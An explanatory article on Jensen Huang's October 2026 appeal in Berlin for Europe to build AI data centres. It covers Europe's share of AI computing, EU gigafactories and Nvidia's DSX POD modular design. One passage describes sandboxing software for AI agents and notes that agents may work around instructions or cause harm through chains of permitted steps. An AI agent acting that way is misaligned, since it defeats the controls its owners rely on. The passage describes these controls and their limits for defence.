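# Jensen Huang's October 2026 appeal to Europe to build AI data centres

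## What did Jensen Huang ask of Europe in October 2026?

On 21 October 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, told an audience in Berlin that Europe should produce artificial intelligence as well as consume it. That would require many more data centres, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI models. Huang presented a module for setting them up faster, which workers assemble in a factory and deliver in a container. He gave the keynote in the Tempodrom, an events hall, during GTC, Nvidia's conference for developers and investors, which ran from 20 to 22 October. *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector* (McHugh, 2026), an Associated Press report, put the audience at some 3,000 developers, analysts and journalists.

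Huang gave the speech at the end of a tour that had already taken him through London, Paris, Stockholm and Dublin, according to KSL's *Nvidia's Huang hails Europe's AI potential, flanked by robot ducks* (2026), a Reuters report. Along the way, he told political leaders that Europe must act boldly or may never take part in the AI race, according to IT之家's *英伟达黄仁勋劝诫欧洲各国* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's reporting.

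Huang has a financial stake in this advice. Nvidia sells most of the chips that such data centres use, and Reuters noted that the company's early lead in processors and software for robots gives it a commercial interest in the success of European industry. His argument may still be right, but each step is worth checking separately, because the last one leads to an order for Nvidia's equipment.

### What Nvidia sells, and its vocabulary

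Nvidia designs chips, the systems that connect them and the software that runs on them, but leaves manufacturing to other companies. Its main product is the GPU, or graphics processing unit, a chip that carries out thousands of simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images in computer games. The chips also suit AI, because modern AI models mostly multiply and add very large tables of numbers, and a GPU can do many of those sums at the same time.

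Huang told the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, in a public conversation in Berlin that German companies had helped Nvidia expand beyond PC games, its only market in 2000. He said ELSA then brought Nvidia into workstations for engineers, and Audi brought it into cars in 2005, according to a Chinese translation of the conversation in 观察者网's *“没技术，谈啥监管？”黄仁勋点完德国* (2026). By June 2026 investors valued Nvidia at roughly $5 trillion, making it the most valuable company in the world, according to Boak's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says society needs 'new social norms'* (2026).

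In the AI industry, "compute" means the computing capacity available for training and running AI models. Training is the long process that sets a model's internal numbers. Running the model means giving it questions or data and getting results back, which also takes compute each time. The results come in tokens, small units of text or other data; a long word may take up several. A language model writes one token at a time, and each requires another round of calculation. Nvidia therefore measures a data centre's output in tokens, much as a power station's owner counts kilowatt-hours.

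Nvidia calls a data centre built to train and run AI models an "AI factory", because electricity and data go in and tokens come out. The company has not always used the term in the same way. In a blog post on Huang's 2025 keynote in Paris, it kept "AI factory" for centres that companies build for their own use, to earn revenue, and used "AI infrastructure" where the owner sells the capacity to others. The European Union also calls its own publicly funded computing centres AI factories, so a politician and an Nvidia salesman may mean different kinds of facility when they use the term.

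Much of what Nvidia announces for data centres is a reference design, a tested plan that Nvidia publishes and other companies build from and sell. When Huang presents a new kind of data centre, he is presenting drawings, specifications and Nvidia's own components. Other companies have to build it, and someone else has to find the land and electricity.

### The argument for producing AI in Europe

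Huang began with a forecast, telling the conference that "every company in Europe will become an AI company." He had described what this would look like two days earlier, in his conversation with Merz. He said each company would have two factories, a real one and a nearly identical digital copy, which engineers call a digital twin. Most people in German industry would work inside the digital copy. A car maker would design and test a digital car there, and robots would build the physical one, which would carry its own AI system. Each company would make both a product and the "brain" that goes into it.

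This is a bold prediction. In Berlin, Huang supported it mostly by naming partners, repeatedly mentioning Siemens, Mercedes-Benz and Audi. Large manufacturers with big engineering departments are the most likely to work the way he describes, so they are weaker evidence about suppliers with eighty employees, of which Germany has many.

Huang then made his appeal, saying that consuming AI is not enough to belong to the AI economy: "you want to be producing the AI." A European company produces AI if it trains its own model. In Nvidia's vocabulary, it also produces AI if it runs someone else's model in a nearby data centre, because the data centre generates tokens whoever made the model. An American cloud company could own that data centre. Huang's statement covers all of these cases, though they would leave Europe with very different amounts of control.

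Huang argued that companies should care where their AI comes from because of data. He told Merz that Germany's data is one of the country's natural resources and holds its culture, values, knowledge and experience, and that Germany should bring in the technology to use it. He had made a similar argument in Paris in June 2025, when he promoted "sovereign AI", meaning AI systems that a country controls itself. Good Morning America's *Nvidia chief calls AI the greatest equalizer* quotes him as saying, "The data belongs to you." He made a related point to German engineers worried about their jobs, saying "That knowledge belongs to you" and that AI "can only augment your capability", according to EconoTimes' *Merz Seeks Annual AI Talks With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), which drew on Nvidia's account of the conversation.

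The worry behind this is real. 虎嗅网's *黄仁勋怒批欧洲* (2026), a Chinese analysis of Europe's position, describes how industrial data flows from European companies to American clouds, and how the same companies then pay for access to the models. Whether more data centres in Europe would change this depends on who owns them and whose models run there. The appeal to produce AI does not settle either question.

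Huang said that no other region has devoted itself to machinery and electronics "at the level of precision and craft" that Europe has. He argued that this gives Europe an advantage in physical AI, which controls machines such as robots, vehicles and factory equipment. His argument has some merit because a robot, unlike a chatbot, depends on the quality of its joints, motors and sensors, and the companies that make those well also hold years of records of how machines move, wear and fail. Europe has machine builders, but it has no company of its own on the scale of Nvidia, OpenAI or Anthropic, and it would be hard to build one now.

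Agile Robots, a German company, plans to make 1,000 to 2,000 small humanoid robots with Nvidia in 2027, its chief executive Zhaopeng Chen told Reuters, with production due to begin in late 2026. The partnership shows the division of labour that the argument implies, in which Europe builds the robot's body and Nvidia supplies much of its computing technology.

The last step, from physical AI to data centres at home, follows least easily. Developers train a robot's AI in a data centre, often on simulated movements, and then load the finished model onto a chip inside the machine. The data centre and the robot factory don't need to be in the same country for this, so a company in Munich can rent GPUs in Iowa. Concluding that Europe needs data centres because it is good at machines therefore requires another premise, and two were offered in Berlin.

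One of them is scarcity. "The big bottleneck is compute," said Jeannette zu Fürstenberg of General Catalyst, a firm that invests in AI companies, before the keynote. McHugh put Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 5 per cent, against 75 per cent for the United States. Scarcity is a good reason to want more capacity, but it justifies building in Europe only if renting abroad is too expensive, slow or uncertain. The other premise is control, and Huang's remarks about data are relevant here. Some companies, hospitals and ministries cannot or will not send their data abroad, so a data centre in Iowa would not meet their needs. Together the two premises make a fair case for building in Europe, but they do not establish how much to build. Serving hospitals and ministries would take much less computing than training the largest models.

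Huang had made this appeal before. On his European tour in June 2025, he forecast that AI computing capacity in Europe would grow tenfold "in just two years" and outlined plans for 20 AI factories, according to InnovationAus' *Nvidia to build first AI cloud for industrial applications in Germany*. He said then that Europe had "awakened". Sixteen months later, he described a European AI economy that "is starting". The forecast still had eight months to run. Europe's small share of world capacity did not show whether the forecast was on track, because that share would have stayed the same if capacity had grown tenfold everywhere.

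The keynote's main offer did not cover energy, which Huang had earlier described as part of AI's infrastructure. dig.watch's *Conversation with Jensen Huang, President and CEO of NVIDIA* (2026) summarised the five layers he listed at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026: energy, chips, cloud services, AI models and the applications built on them. Nvidia can sell Europe the chips and a plan for the building around them, but the energy to run them has to come from European power stations and grids.

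### The remark about Germany, and the exchange on regulation

Huang was cheerful in the keynote, saying, "Europe's AI economy is starting, and it's accelerating, and it's great to see." Many Germans had seen gloomier comments from him in the news two days earlier. Euronews published *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns Germany is falling behind in AI race* (2026) on the evening of 19 October, and Rundschau Online's *„Nichts schmerzt mich mehr“* (2026) had a headline in which he saw Germany as "so weit abgehängt" (left so far behind).

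On that same day Huang shared a stage with Merz at the Invest in Germany Summit, the German government's meeting for investors. He had made the remark in London on 16 October, not to the chancellor in person, according to 环球时报's *黄仁勋直接对德国总理说：欧洲都没这个技术* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times that cites the American broadcaster CNBC. 观察者网's *黄仁勋惋惜* (2026) also traces it to an interview in London. Huang said there that nothing pained him more than to see a country with such a record in technology so far behind, and that perhaps the reason was that Europeans think too much about everything. He said Germany had plenty of talented people and should simply get going.

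Huang criticised Britain in similar terms that week. He said the British have clever people, a fine culture, a young and lively society and a million reasons to succeed, yet still find a reason not to try. He thought they also overcomplicated things.

Huang's complaint does little to explain why Europe has few AI data centres. National temperament is hard to measure, and the complaint does not distinguish an undecided company from one that decided long ago and is waiting for a grid connection, the permission and physical link that let a site draw a set amount of electricity. Advice to get going helps only the undecided company. His warning is consistent with the keynote, however, because a country can be far behind and speeding up. In London he was speaking to journalists about governments and national habits, and in Berlin to developers and business partners, some of whom he hoped would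 place orders. ntv's *Nvidia-Chef fordert von deutscher Wirtschaft Fokus auf Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that he kept up the pressure on the day of the keynote, calling on German business to concentrate fully on using AI.

Huang spoke to Merz in person about regulation. The summit was friendly, and *Germany signs AI partnership with Nvidia at Berlin investment summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the German economy ministry signed a memorandum of understanding with Nvidia there. Merz asked how Europe should regulate AI, which he thought should be neither left alone nor regulated excessively. Huang replied that safety matters and has to advance together with capability. He said technology companies must first develop the technology that makes AI safe, since nobody can regulate what does not exist. Companies must then adopt the best available practices, with rules from industry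 and government added on top. He said these rules should apply to particular uses of AI, as they do for products that use the internet, and not to the underlying technology as a whole.

He added that if the industry cannot flourish, there will be nothing to regulate. Merz said Europe needed common rules, at least at the European level and ideally worldwide. Huang cut in and asked him to give Germany and the industry a chance.

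Huang's widely repeated line about having nothing to regulate combines two claims. One is that safety rules depend on safety technology, which is reasonable because a law that requires a test is of little use if no such test exists. The claim that Europe should hold back its rules until it has its own AI industry is much weaker. Europeans already use AI from American and Chinese companies every day, so there is something to regulate even if no European firm ever trains a large model. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, applies to systems that companies sell in the Union, wherever those companies are based. Huang could answer that the cost of compliance falls hardest on young local firms, and he may be right, but that is an argument for lighter duties on small companies.

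AI rules also explain little about a lack of data centres. The AI Act covers AI models and systems and how people use them, while other laws govern planning permission, land and electricity. A government could follow all of Huang's advice on regulation without shortening the queue for grid connections.

The emphasis of Huang's comments on regulation had shifted over the year. In June he told the Associated Press that AI needs some government regulation and safety standards. In September he told the Dreamforce conference, "We don't need any new laws" (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). The same week, at a meeting on AI held by King Charles, he asked lawmakers to regulate products and not to treat AI like social media (Stanciuc, 2026, *Regulate the products*). These statements are consistent if he means that existing law on cars, medical devices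 and other goods can cover the AI inside them, but less so if "safety standards" means new duties for the companies that build the most capable models. Merz, who wants at least European rules, did not get an answer in Berlin about which Huang meant.

### What Nvidia showed in Berlin

The keynote mixed Nvidia's own products with those of its partners. The main items were these:

- DSX POD, a reference design for factory-built data-centre modules. Nvidia says that installing one takes as little as two weeks, down from six months.
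- Vera Rubin, the current generation of Nvidia processors and systems, which does the computing inside the module.
- OpenShell and Sentry, software for controlling what AI applications may do.
- Self-driving technology that Mercedes-Benz is developing with Nvidia. Its chief executive, Ola Källenius, said it could cut road deaths from human error to zero.
- Robots from European companies, among them small duck-shaped ones from the French start-up Pollen Robotics that joined Huang on stage.

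DSX POD drew the most attention and is the most directly relevant to the appeal for data centres. Huang said it "will change the way people build AI centers". The Associated Press, which misprints the name as "DSK Pod", reported that set-up time would fall from months to days, which is less precise than the two weeks Reuters gives. The two-week figure applies to a site where the foundations, power, cooling and network connections are ready before the containers arrive.

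OpenShell and Sentry belong to a separate debate, about how to control AI agents. Many companies now use these systems, which carry out tasks over many steps by themselves, opening files, writing and running programs, and sending messages along the way. An agent that misreads its instructions or works around them can do damage before anyone notices. As McHugh describes it, Nvidia's remedy is to restrict the agent from outside. The agent works in a "sandbox", a closed-off part of a computer system from which it can reach only what its owner allows, and the software blocks it if it breaks company policy. This protection does not rely on the model's good behaviour. For example, if the policy forbids sending customer records to an outside address, the software blocks any attempt by the agent to do so.

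The later version of ABC News' *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector* (2026) calls OpenShell open source, meaning anyone may inspect and adapt its code. That should matter to a European company that wants to know what its American supplier's software is doing.

In Paris the year before, Huang had instead imagined 70 or 80 other AIs surrounding the one doing the task, watching it and keeping it from going "off the rails". A written policy enforced by a barrier is easier to check than many supervising models, but it can only block what the policy forbids. It will not stop an agent that does harm through a series of permitted steps, or one whose owner wants the harm done.

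This software is an example of what Huang asked for when he told Merz that safety technology has to come before safety rules. It may make cautious companies more willing to use agents on their own systems, which would increase demand for computing in Europe without adding to the supply.

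## How far behind is Europe in AI computing, and what is it already building?

Europe's lack of computing is the easiest part of Huang's case to quantify. McHugh put Europe's share of global AI computing at 5 per cent and the United States' at 75 per cent, but gave no source or date. European leaders had been using much the same figures for weeks. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, cited them in Vienna on 14 September 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Lagarde*). A few days earlier her predecessor, Mario Draghi, had written in the Financial Times that the EU had less than 5 per cent (Feng, 2026, *不足5%！欧洲AI算力全球占比悬殊，德拉吉呼吁欧洲大规模建设AI数据中心*).

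### Where the 5 and 75 per cent come from

Both figures probably come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI chips and data centres. The Centre for Future Generations' policy proposal, *Special Compute Zones*, credits Epoch with them. Haag (2025) gives the least rounded version in *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, a note for the US Federal Reserve. Based on Epoch's data up to July 2025, it is 74 per cent for the United States, 14 for China and 4.8 for the EU.

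Epoch AI counts GPU clusters, which are large groups of linked AI chips. According to its data notes, its researchers find them through press releases, news articles, web searches and reports on model training. They record or estimate how many chips each cluster has and how many operations per second those chips can perform. They then add up the clusters in each country to calculate the shares.

This method counts only publicly known clusters. These make up an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing, so the shares are based on a sample. Epoch believes the sample is broadly representative, though coverage varies between companies and types of hardware. Chinese data are especially patchy, and if China has much more computing than the list shows, the true American and European shares are lower.

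The figure for Europe actually covers only the EU. Grimm's *Building liberal compute* gives the same 74 per cent for the United States and 14 per cent for China, but 6 per cent for "Europe". The extra percentage point probably comes from Britain, Norway, Switzerland and other countries outside the Union.

Estimates differ slightly even between two Federal Reserve publications. One of them, *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026), also uses Epoch's data up to July 2025, and measures capacity in exaflops, or quintillions of operations per second. It lists 1,401 exaflops in the United States, 359 in China, 84.5 in the EU and 197 everywhere else, which gives the United States 69 per cent of the total and the EU 4 per cent. Across the two publications, the American lead over the EU is between 15 and 17 to 1.

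In the same data, the EU had about 10 per cent of the capacity on the list at the start of 2023. By July 2025 its capacity had grown fivefold, while America's had grown almost eighteenfold.

More recent estimates broadly support the figures McHugh used. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 count based on customs records instead of known clusters. It finds that 72 per cent of AI computing since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, leaving 18 per cent for Europe and everyone else. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, includes Britain and Norway and puts Europe's share at roughly 5 per cent in 2026, down from 6 or 7 per cent in early 2025. So 5 per cent was a reasonable figure for the whole of Europe in October 2026, although it was originally an older figure for the EU alone.

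Europe 2031 projects that the European AI data centres it lists will reach about 2 gigawatts of power by the end of 2026. It estimates the world total at about 30 gigawatts at the start of the year, growing by a factor of 2.2 a year, which would bring it to 66 gigawatts by the end. Europe's share would then be about 3 per cent, but this is probably too low because the list leaves out sites below 10 megawatts and AI chips inside general-purpose data centres.

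### Why other measures show a smaller gap

Europe looks much less far behind in data centres of all kinds. Lagarde said in November 2025 that Europe's data centres had a capacity of 16 gigawatts in 2024 and America's 48, a ratio of 3 to 1, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI delay may affect Europe’s future, says ECB chief* (2025). Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, makes it 5 to 1 for the EU alone, Quinn reports. Counting buildings narrows the gap further:

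| Measure | Europe | United States | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of known AI computing, July 2025 | 4.8% (EU) | 74% | 15 to 1 | Haag |
| Private investment in AI, 2013–2024 | about $50 billion (EU) | over $470 billion | over 9 to 1 | Haag |
| Data-centre power added in 2024 | 1.6 GW (EU) | 5.8 GW | 3.6 to 1 | Haag |
| Power of all data centres, 2024 | 16 GW (Europe) | 48 GW | 3 to 1 | Free Malaysia Today |
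| Number of data centres, 2024 | about 2,250 (EU) | 4,049 | 1.8 to 1 | Haag |

Most of the difference comes from what the data centres do. The power figures include those that store bank records, deliver video and run company email, which Europe has been building for decades. The big AI clusters are recent, and a handful of American companies bought most of the chips. A gigawatt of new GPUs also does far more AI calculations than a gigawatt of ordinary servers.

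The number of data centres is the least informative measure, because a small server room counts as much as a campus with hundreds of thousands of GPUs. In Haag's count, China has 379 data centres and Britain has 484, yet China is second in the world in AI computing. Euronews (2026) reports a higher American figure, 5,427 in 2025, which it says is more than ten times the number in any other country. That comparison understates Europe's position because it counts each European country separately.

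Spending is a better guide to future capacity. America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. Some of that $670 billion pays for data centres in Europe.

Computing also doesn't fully explain who makes the leading models. Lagarde said that the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, China 35, and France and Britain one each. If the number of models were proportional to computing, China would have produced about 11 to America's 59, and Europe about four. China may have more computing than the lists show, but it would need about three times the listed amount to account for 35 models. Europe is short of something besides GPUs, such as companies that want to train large models.

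### Whose computing is it?

All the shares of computing above are based on where the data centres are. A data centre in Dublin counts as European even if Microsoft owns it and rents it to a company in California. This matters because most of the data centres under construction in Europe serve the American technology giants, according to Draghi. American companies also hold nearly 70 per cent of Europe's cloud market, 虎嗅网 reports.

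Ownership is more lopsided. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, wherever the chips were, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. European owners shared the remaining quarter or so with other American companies and the rest of the world.

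None of these lists measures how much AI computing Europeans use. If a Munich company rents GPUs in Iowa, they appear as American in every list. Epoch AI warns that its ownership data do not measure use, and that most developers of the most advanced models do not own the chips they work with. European companies also have a reason to rent abroad. Barczentewicz's *Build, don't block* cites market research by SemiAnalysis to argue that the top tier of rentable AI computing is outside Europe.

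European companies may therefore use more than 5 per cent of the world's AI computing while owning less than that. Renting computing abroad eases the shortage, but a trading partner could withdraw access to AI or change the terms, a danger Lagarde described in Vienna.

### What catching up would take

Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing, with 75 in the United States and 5 in Europe. Europe would need 15 times its present capacity to match the United States. If it reached that level and no one else added capacity, the world total would rise to 170 units, and Europe and the United States would each have 44 per cent. To hold 75 per cent itself, Europe would need 285 units, or 57 times what it has now.

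In practice America is growing fast. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Suppose capacity on both sides of the Atlantic grows at that rate:

| | Europe | United States | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 | 75 | 70 |
| After one year | 12.5 | 187.5 | 175 |
| After two years | 31.3 | 468.8 | 437.5 |

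If AI computing capacity grows 2.5 times a year in both America and Europe, the ratio stays at 15 to 1, but the absolute gap also grows 2.5 times a year. To catch up in five years, Europe's capacity would have to grow about 4.3 times a year while America's grew 2.5 times.

Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one*, reported that a group including the economist Philippe Aghion, a Nobel laureate, and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager wants Europe to have 15 per cent of the world's AI computing by 2030. Testimony from RAND, a research organisation, also recommends setting EU targets as a share of the world total. The period from 2023 to 2025 supports this approach, because the EU would have met a target of quadrupling its own capacity even as its share fell by more than half.

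Europe 2031 forecasts about 370 gigawatts of AI computing worldwide by 2031, so Europe would need about 56 gigawatts to have a 15 per cent share. Companies and governments have announced sites totalling about 21 gigawatts. The forecast also assumes that chip makers are already producing close to the maximum, so most of the extra GPUs for Europe would otherwise have gone to American sites.

Most of the growth in EU computing capacity that Epoch AI knew to be planned in mid-2025 depends on four sites in France. In the Federal Reserve's tally of those plans, capacity grows from 84.5 exaflops to about 2,600 by the end of 2030, with nearly all the increase in 2028. That increase matches the four French sites in Epoch's list of clusters. One is a one-gigawatt campus planned by Fluidstack, and the other three are planned by Sesterce. Without them, the EU would have only about 300 exaflops.

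The American plans are just as uncertain. In the tally, the United States reaches nearly 41,000 exaflops in 2030, which would keep the ratio at about 16 to 1. About half of that appears to be a rumoured Meta campus that Epoch marks as unlikely. Without it, the ratio falls to 8 to 1. Neither ratio is a forecast, because companies have announced many more projects since the tally. But the difference between them shows that a few large sites can change Europe's position.

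### What Nvidia promised in Paris

Huang's 2025 tour produced the largest set of European plans involving Nvidia. On 11 June that year, NVIDIA (2025) announced that its partners in France, Italy and Britain would install more than 3,000 exaflops of Blackwell systems, the generation before Vera Rubin. That appears to be 35 times the total Epoch had found in the EU that summer.

But the two figures are not comparable, because a chip performs more operations per second when it works with shorter, less exact numbers. The Federal Reserve's totals use 16-bit numbers, and Epoch's estimates for the same Blackwell chip double at 8 bits. Nvidia did not specify the length it used, but its chip counts suggest it was shorter than 16 bits.

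Nvidia announced 18,000 Grace Blackwell systems in France for Mistral AI, the country's best-known developer of AI models. It also announced 14,000 Blackwell GPUs in Britain with Nebius and Nscale, two companies that rent out AI computing. By Epoch's method, these 32,000 units would provide about 80 exaflops at 16 bits, or 125 if each French "system" holds two GPUs. The rest of the 3,000 exaflops would have to come from counting operations on shorter numbers, from later phases and from an Italian supercomputer of unstated size.

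In Germany, NVIDIA (2025) promised an "industrial AI cloud" with 10,000 GPUs for manufacturers to design products, simulate factories and train robots. Deutsche Telekom, the country's largest telecoms company, was to operate it. Hacker, in *NVIDIA and Deutsche Telekom Partner to Advance Germany’s Sovereign AI*, called it Germany's largest single AI deployment.

That was a big step for Germany but a small one by world standards. Global AI computing had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The H100 is an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick. The stated numbers for France, Britain and Germany add up to 42,000 units. If each is counted as one GPU, they equal roughly 105,000 H100s, or 0.7 per cent of the 15 million.

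It is uncertain how much of this was running by late 2026. Nvidia gave a total in exaflops, chip numbers for some of the first phases and few dates, so outsiders can't easily check which projects are finished. Nscale has had trouble elsewhere. 虎嗅网 reports that in October 2026 Microsoft pulled out of a data centre Nscale was planning in Essex, because the site could not get power until after 2030. The centre was due to open in 2027, and the British government had called it the country's largest sovereign AI data centre, even though Microsoft was going to be its main customer. Nscale and Nebius could still have installed their 14,000 GPUs at other sites.

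Even full delivery of those first phases would not have changed Europe's position much. Under Epoch's assumptions about power use, 42,000 Blackwell GPUs need about 100 megawatts, a twentieth of the 2 gigawatts that Europe 2031 forecasts for the continent by the end of 2026.

Huang's forecast of tenfold growth in two years looks doubtful for the same reason. Europe's capacity would have had to more than triple each year. World capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026, according to Epoch, so Europe's share should have risen noticeably if the forecast was on track, but it fell if Europe 2031 is right. The plans tallied by the Federal Reserve would increase EU capacity only about threefold from July 2025 to the end of 2027, compared with elevenfold for the United States.

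### The EU's AI factories and gigafactories

Alongside these private plans, the EU has publicly funded AI factories, often at existing supercomputer sites. Nvidia's June 2025 announcement mentioned new ones with the Italian consortium CINECA and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. In September 2025, Germany also opened JUPITER, Europe's first "exascale" supercomputer (Eunews, 2025), which can perform more than a quintillion operations per second. That speed was measured with much longer numbers than AI uses, so it can't be compared directly with the figure Nvidia promised in Paris, which is about 3,000 times higher.

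Public centres like these hold a shrinking share of AI computing capacity worldwide. Universities and other public bodies controlled 60 per cent of it in 2019 and now have less than 20 per cent, according to Science|Business' *State of AI 2025*. Governments have spent at most about $600 million on a single system, while companies have spent $7 billion on one.

The "gigafactories" are the EU's attempt to build at the companies' scale. They are what the industry calls GPU clusters, as interface, a European think tank, points out. Hacker described the German project as a 100,000-GPU programme, backed by the EU, Germany and partners, that would go online in 2027.

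With Blackwell GPUs, one such site would have about 250 exaflops by Epoch's measure, three times the EU total on Epoch's list in July 2025. The EU planned five such sites, which together would have about 1,250 exaflops, still less than the US total on that list.

The EU has pledged €20 billion for the gigafactories. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in September 2025 that the Commission had received proposals worth €230 billion. The proposals are not commitments, and most of the money would have to come from sources other than the EU. Draghi doubted that governments could provide it, since public debt was on course to reach 93 per cent of GDP in the following decade. Lagarde has put Europe's data-centre gap over ten years at up to €600 billion, 30 times the EU's pledge.

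The 2027 date was always ambitious. According to Europe 2031, large AI data centres take several years to build even in optimistic cases. The paper forecasts that most of the capacity from decisions made in 2026 will arrive in 2030 or 2031. A gigafactory without a site under construction by late 2026 would almost certainly miss the 2027 date.

Finding customers may be as hard as raising money. According to interface, the owner of a GPU cluster can either sign up one very large customer, usually a company that develops advanced AI models, or rent capacity to many smaller ones as they need it. The EU's plan is close to the single-customer model, which works in the United States because most such developers are there. Europe has few companies that could use 100,000 GPUs.

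Draghi sees the same problem in the private market. Banks and investors want long contracts before they pay for a data centre, but European companies tend to buy computing a year at a time because they do not know how quickly they will adopt AI. That is why Nscale and similar companies sell most of their capacity to American buyers. He wants large European companies to pool their orders, and some have started. The chip-equipment maker ASML, the consultancy Capgemini, the travel-technology company Amadeus and others have agreed to buy computing from Mistral over several years, to help pay for one gigawatt of capacity by 2030.

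## What is DSX POD, and how could it be installed in two weeks?

A European company that has money, customers and a building for an AI data centre still has to install the computers and get them working together. Nvidia says this normally takes about six months. DSX POD is Nvidia's design for doing most of this work in a factory, which would leave as little as 14 days of work on site.

### The ordinary way to equip a data centre

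NVIDIA (2026) set out the usual order of work in a technical blog post on the day of the keynote. Teams choose a site, design its power and cooling, plan the layout, and install racks and cables. They then test the network and the computers in stages before bringing the service online.

Several trades work in the same hall during installation. Movers wheel in the racks, which are server cabinets weighing more than a tonne each, and electricians connect them to the power supply. Pipefitters connect the racks to the cooling system, flush the pipes to keep grit out of the narrow channels above the chips, fill them with coolant and check for leaks. Technicians lay optical fibre between the racks. A large cluster has many thousands of cables, and each must be plugged into the right socket.

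Engineers test single servers first, then whole racks, then groups of racks, and finally the full cluster. They can't go straight to the full cluster, because a training run spreads one calculation over many GPUs and runs only as fast as the slowest. One dirty fibre connector can delay thousands of chips, and it is much easier to find among 72 GPUs than among 40,000.

These jobs also depend on one another. A rack can't run at full power until its cooling works, and nobody can test the network between two racks until both are running. A late pump can leave the network engineers with nothing to do, and they may be working elsewhere by the time it arrives. The industry analyst Kerravala (2026) writes in *Nvidia turns the AI factory into a product* that such specialists are scarce, especially in Europe.

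In his keynote, Huang said that a one-gigawatt AI factory costs about $50 billion and should bring in roughly $40 billion a year, so opening three months late means losing $10 billion in revenue. He assumes that the operator can sell everything the data centre produces from the first day. He also counts postponed income as lost, which is partly fair because chips lose value as newer ones come out, whether or not they are running. An operator who has not yet paid for the chips loses much less by waiting.

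### What happens in the factory and on the site

For DSX POD, Nvidia's engineers decide where the racks stand in the container, how its structure carries their weight, how power, coolant and data reach them, and how a technician gets in to replace a broken part. ServerNews' *NVIDIA научилась разворачивать ИИ-ЦОД за две недели вместо полугода* (2026), a Russian article based partly on reporting by Data Center Knowledge, explains that partner companies build the containers, fit the equipment, adapt the power and cooling systems, and install and maintain the finished units.

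Workers in the partner's factory do most of what tradespeople would otherwise do in the data hall. IT之家's *黄仁勋发布AI“预制工厂”DSX POD* (2026) lists these tasks: fitting the computers and network equipment, laying cables, connecting power to the racks, installing the cooling pipes and checking that everything works. A crew can repeat the same job many times, with spare parts and test equipment close by. Nvidia therefore expects fewer installation mistakes and less disruption when a part arrives late.

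Meanwhile, a team at the customer's site lays foundations and brings in electricity, cooling and network connections. This overlap could save as much time as the factory's efficiency. Suppose preparing a site takes ten months and equipping it afterwards takes six, for a total of sixteen. If a factory assembles and delivers the containers during the site work, the data centre could be running after ten and a half months, even if the factory crew works no faster than a crew in a hall would.

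The next step is transporting the containers, which is harder than shipping ordinary servers because a POD travels with its pipes joined and its cables plugged in. A joint that was tight in the factory may leak after a thousand kilometres by road. Nvidia lists transport among the stages during which the equipment must stay within its mechanical, electrical, thermal and network limits, and says its engineering work on the design includes structural loading, reliability and testing.

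At the site, workers put the containers in place, connect them to the power, coolant and network, and start them up. A factory can test one POD thoroughly, but the connections between dozens of PODs exist only after the containers have arrived, and a large training run uses those connections all the time. Some of the staged testing done at an ordinary data centre therefore still has to happen on site.

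### What one POD contains

Kerravala and ServerNews both report that each POD holds seven Vera Rubin NVL72 racks. At 72 GPUs per rack, that is 504 GPUs. The container also holds the network, cooling and electrical equipment the racks need.

The often-repeated figure of 17 kilometres of cabling covers only the "scale-out" network, which links the racks in a POD to one another. Kerravala adds about 20 kilometres of copper for NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between the GPUs inside a rack, which brings the total to about 37 kilometres.

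Some of this work is normally done off site even without DSX POD. Manufacturers usually install the NVLink copper, nearly three kilometres per rack, before an NVL72 rack leaves the factory. DSX POD also moves off site the installation of the other 17 kilometres and of the pipes and power lines around the racks.

It is less clear whether a POD is one container or several. ServerNews describes a containerised unit used as a building block for AI factories. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA DSX POD* (2026), which summarises Nvidia's press release, describes a complete AI factory built inside "modular containers". Both descriptions fit if each POD is one container and an AI factory consists of many PODs. Seven racks, each about 60 centimetres wide, would take up a little over four metres of a standard 12-metre shipping container, leaving room for switches and cooling equipment. But a manufacturer could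 also put some of that equipment in a second container.

| Feature | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 7 Vera Rubin NVL72 | Kerravala; ServerNews |
| GPUs | 504 | 7 × 72 |
| Cables between racks | about 17 km | Kerravala |
| NVLink copper inside racks | about 20 km | Kerravala |
| Power input | 800 volts, direct current | ServerNews |
| Cooling | liquid, with pipes fitted in the factory | IT之家; ServerNews |

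### How many PODs fill a 100-megawatt site?

The answer depends on how much power a rack uses, and neither IT之家 nor ServerNews reports a figure for DSX POD. Epoch AI's assumptions for the older Blackwell chips imply about 2.4 kilowatts of data-centre power for each GPU, or roughly 170 kilowatts for a rack of 72. At that rate a POD would need about 1.2 megawatts. Vera Rubin racks probably need more, so the table also shows two higher values:

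| Assumed site power per rack | One POD | PODs on a 100 MW site | GPUs on the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 kW | 1.2 MW | 84 | about 42,300 |
| 200 kW | 1.4 MW | 71 | about 35,800 |
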